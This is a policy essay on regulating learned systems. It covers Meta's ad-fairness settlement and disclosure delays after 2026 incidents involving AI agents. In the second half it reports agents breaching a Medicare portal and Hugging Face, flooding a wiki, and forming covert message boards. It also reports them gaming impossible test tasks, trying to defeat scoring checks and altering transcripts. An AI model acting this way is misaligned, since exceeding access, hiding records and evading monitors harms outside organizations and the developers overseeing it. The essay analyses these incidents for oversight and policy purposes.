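total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a learned prediction of how likely the user is to click. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.10, and the software predicts a click rate of 3% for one user and 1% for another. The ad's value is 0.40 for the first user (10 × 0.03 + 0.10) and 0.20 for the second (10 × 0.01 + 0.10). If a shoe ad is worth 0.30 to both, the first user sees the apartment ad and the second sees the shoe ad. If the prediction tends to be lower for Black users, fewer of them will see the apartment ad, even though the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

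The settlement measures the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual views|

Meta weights eligible users by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days, so people who use Facebook more count for more.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of actual views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
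| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 24, and the variance is half of that, 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the views from white users to the other groups to match the eligible audience.

Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System, measures this gap while an ad is running and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the example above, multiplying the bid for the second user by 2.5 would raise the ad's value to 0.35, enough to beat the shoe ad. The adjustments come from a model that Meta trained on past data, which uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap. The system does not receive any individual's race or sex. Meta corrected one learned strategy with another, and the department did not need an explanation of either because it could check the result.

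### Targets, results and the reviewer

The two sides signed the settlement before agreeing on numerical targets, which they set in January 2023. The targets specify what share of housing ads must stay within a variance of 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Target | Result |
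|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly easier targets for ads with at least 300 views. The share of those ads within 10% for race rose from 81.3% in late 2023 to 83.8% in mid-2024, against a target of 80.1%.

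Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the department had to approve the choice. Neither side could propose a firm that it had already hired in the case, and a candidate had to disclose other work for either side over the previous five years. These terms are stricter than New York's rules, which let an employer or software vendor hire its own auditor without the city's approval. The RealPage settlement is stricter still, because the department picks the monitor.

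The main weakness was probably Guidehouse's reliance on Meta's data, rather than a lack of independence. Guidehouse recalculated every variance and matched Meta's results exactly, but it used totals that Meta had supplied. It had no records of individual users from the reporting period, so it created artificial data to test Meta's sampling and race estimates. These tests could reveal an error in the method but could not confirm that the totals described what people had seen on Facebook.

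Imana and colleagues checked from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the system to it. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This result is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated those figures from the average audience of the corrected ads, which made those ads look close to the target.

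Another comparison does not depend on that estimate. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads but had not agreed on public targets for them. When the researchers ran the same hair-care ad with different labels, Black users made up 43% to 44% of the audience for the housing version, 55% to 60% for the job and credit versions, and 60% to 65% with no label. The system had a large effect on the housing version, the only one covered by a binding target, and a small effect on the other two. This suggests that the target mattered more than the technology, although the test covered only one ad in one state.

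### Meeting the target without helping anyone

An operator may meet a target in a way that nobody wanted. The target in the Meta settlement is based on ad views rather than the number of people who see an ad. If an apartment ad is shown once to each of 50 men and 50 times to one woman, the views are split equally between the sexes, even though only one woman has seen the ad.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target by correcting only the smaller ads, leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers describe this as a gap in the terms and do not report that Meta has exploited it.

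They found that with the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair-care ad, both groups they compared saw it less often. Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that had seen it more. A different method, which divided the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of fairness.

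These problems all have fairly simple remedies, such as counting people, setting separate targets for large ads and forbidding a fall in total reach. But the department would have had to think of them in advance.

The settlement also depended on the government's continued attention. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026, with a report every four months. As of December 2025, its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, listed five reports, the last for the period that ended in August 2024. The public therefore has no verified results for the last 22 months of scheduled oversight, and the targets do not bind Meta after the settlement ends.

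In April 2025, President Trump changed federal policy by ordering agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. This legal theory matters especially for learned systems, because an operator can truthfully say that nobody chose the unequal results.

### Which harms can have a target?

Outcome targets suit housing ads unusually well because the law already names the protected groups, Meta can count every view, and the eligible audience provides a benchmark that both sides could accept. Even so, the targets cover only sex and estimated race. The Fair Housing Act also protects people with disabilities and families with children, but a skew against them would not have affected Meta's results.

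There is no agreed benchmark for how much a feed should amplify political posts. Twitter was able to measure amplification of 43% and 167% for two parties, but that difference does not show that the law should require equal figures. One party may have written more interesting posts that month, and a rule requiring equal amplification would favour parties whose posts fewer people wanted to read. Legislators would have to define a fair feed before engineers could aim for it.

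When a harm is hard to measure, regulators sometimes limit something easier to measure. In August 2026, a court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026), the settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Meta's platforms unless a parent agrees to more, and lets them choose a feed without personalized ranking. An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of the states will check compliance. The time limit applies whatever the ranking system has learned, but it only indirectly limits harm, since a teenager can see a lot of distressing material in two hours.

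Prices are easy to measure, but to set a price target, a regulator must estimate the competitive level, which is the same problem that makes screening difficult. A regulator could order petrol stations to keep their margins within 5% of the competitive level, whatever their software had learned. But if it set the limit too high, the rule would allow stations to keep overcharging, and if it set the limit too low, some stations would close.

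## When AI agents act and their developers find out later

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task, often for hours, without a person approving each step. Regulators know where to find records of pump prices, ad views and share orders, but an agent with internet access can act in places its developer never thought to check. In 2026, agents at OpenAI entered the systems of another company and of the Australian government. OpenAI found out days or weeks later, although it had built the models and was running them itself.

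The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance program, and found a way around the restrictions when it was denied some information. The other agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and nobody had asked for either intrusion.

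### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

| What OpenAI's agents did | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages during training, from May 12 | An OpenAI team | Around May 26, though not the leaders in charge of incidents | August 5 |
| Entered the Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, while reviewing old records | By August 12 | Government: September 10; public: September 24 |
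| Filled a disused German wiki with posts, by June | The wiki's moderators | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | September 4 |
| Broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | Attack: July 16; OpenAI's role: July 21 |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell the government. The public learned of it two weeks later, 98 days after the intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its agents, but it told Hugging Face that same day and the public the next.

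It is harder to say when OpenAI learned about the wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators had deleted many of the pages, which the researchers rebuilt from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI opened the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published their report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

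Anthropic has had this problem too. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic then called for shared standards on how companies build and secure their tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a US senator asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security. The day before Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular, a testing company, had told OpenAI about a similar mistake. Irregular had invented a target for OpenAI's models to attack, but the name matched a real web address, and the test was accidentally connected to the internet.

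These delays probably understate the problem, because the table cannot include undiscovered intrusions. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Alarms that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exchanged their first messages through an internal service meant to supply them with software. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

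On July 4, the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable. Investigators discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the following day and soon had a new message board.

Several employees had therefore seen part of the problem, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or realize how much it mattered. As with the hotel that rents its pricing software, no single person had all the available knowledge.

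On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model powered the agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

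The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. After another alarm on July 19, OpenAI searched files that its agents had stored outside the company and found credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that it had seen the address of OpenAI's internal service during its own investigation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. This is the company's judgment in hindsight, and the system will work less well if future models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor. A new rule may help more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Under that rule, the alarm on June 27 should have stopped the test two weeks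 before the attack.

### Reconstructing the attack

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation that Goyal and colleagues discuss. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, conducted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three researchers received and how they checked it.

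OpenAI gave the researchers a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, along with transcripts that each recorded one agent's actions and chain of thought. It selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

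To check how complete this material was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so the researchers had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

According to the records, roughly 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

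### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The test gave each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to break in and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test designers estimated that this was impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs, which they had not intended.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything. But in their chains of thought, they predicted that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject data they had obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to make a false success appear genuine. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, hoping to find records of other test runs there.

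As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that they were trying to defeat, so the agents' first shortcut would have worked. An investigator who knew only the test's real rules would have found the attack pointless. The researchers needed the agents' messages and reasoning to explain the attack.

The Decoder had earlier reported a simpler motive, in July, when it wrote that, according to OpenAI, the agents had broken in to steal solutions. If that had been the main reason, storing the solutions more securely might have prevented the attack. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Removing the impossible tasks would have better addressed the motive that METR found.

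The attack also depended on cooperation between agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the rest. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this behavior, just as inspecting one bookseller's pricing rule would not reveal the price spiral that two rules create together.

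Nobody has established how training produced this behavior. OpenAI says it trained the main model to be persistent and work with other agents. During part of that training, agents could use the unintended message board and reach the internet. Training may therefore have rewarded the behavior, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question.

### What remained uncertain

In the pricing examples, a log could be accurate and still not reveal the strategy. Here, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record so that it did not show what they had done. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out more skillful changes. The changes were meant to fool the scoring system, and METR found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

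OpenAI also copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had again gained administrator control of the service that stored it. The researchers think agents probably had not changed the messages, but they did not have the transcripts from that day to check.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the attacking agents. The researchers' agents sometimes overlooked data or made up findings, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summarized a break-in without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. The researchers did not catch any of their agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

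OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigation would cover. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

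METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of the report's wording, though it says the main conclusions were not affected. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not need an invitation, and so would not have this worry.

### How the Australian government found out

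OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages released on November 23. After a review of billions of test and training runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.

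Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on September 19. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement, so OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay in informing the public.

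In October, a parliamentary committee asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, why the company had taken so long to tell the government. He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but accepted that it should have done so sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. The government's investigation was to examine why its systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

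On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The government had not yet set the penalties.

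### Which rules would have shortened the delays?

The table lists the main responses, starting with laws that are already in force and ending with voluntary promises.

| Measure | Legal force | Start | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it |
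| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding, with fines | January 1, 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding, with fines | January 1, 2027 | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Australia's planned standards | Binding once passed | Legislation expected in 2027 | Developers report incidents, including misaligned behavior |
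| Embedded evaluators | Company promise | Announced in September 2026 | Outside evaluators work inside the company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 | Companies set up internal controls and hire outside auditors |

A reporting deadline would have helped most in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to tell the Australian government within 72 hours of August 12, the government would have known by August 15 instead of September 10. A 15-day deadline would have saved two weeks. Neither would have affected the first 55 days, because these deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident.

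The American laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident to Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that read health statistics without permission would not seem to qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report to officials in California.

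The EU has a similar gap. Its code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. The deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its role within a day. The Next Web points out that the posts on the German wiki did not clearly fit the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

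The Commission could do more after an incident by using its power to evaluate models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, so it could ask how the behavior arose in training, which METR had agreed not to investigate. But it has to know about a problem first. It is also doubtful whether the power covers the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the act's duties apply to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release that one.

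Embedded evaluators might have shortened the delay before the Hugging Face attack was linked to OpenAI, or prevented the attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using them in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An outside evaluator who saw the alarms of June 27 and July 5 could have objected to resuming the tests. But OpenAI's own staff had seen those alarms too, so an evaluator would need the authority to stop a test or to warn someone outside the company. The companies' promises are a weak basis for that authority because the companies can withdraw them.

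The White House accord would probably have changed little. Courts cannot make the companies follow it. An outside audit, like the yearly audits of large online platforms, can reveal poor controls, but an auditor who visits occasionally is unlikely to notice an attack that lasts three days.

Australia's plan comes closest to covering what happened. If OpenAI had been required to report misaligned behavior as well as harm to outsiders, it would have had something to report on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator would still have had to read the report and understand it in time. Services Australia needed five days to confirm one weakness in its own portal. A developer that reported every rule-breaking agent could also send far more reports than a small agency can check.

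A deadline that starts at discovery also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that never searches its records never has to report. OpenAI was examining about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and its findings led to apologies and a parliamentary hearing. A competitor that had not searched would have had no findings to apologize for. A reporting law would therefore work better if it also required developers to keep their agents' records and search them regularly.

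Australia is considering a criminal offense that would address this incentive more directly. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a company could be liable for failing to prevent serious misconduct by its models, while companies that report promptly would get some protection. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said no one should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Under this law, a prosecutor might not have to prove that anyone at the company knew what an agent was doing. Courts would then have to decide what a careful developer should have done to prevent the misconduct, and few developers have enough experience with agents to know.
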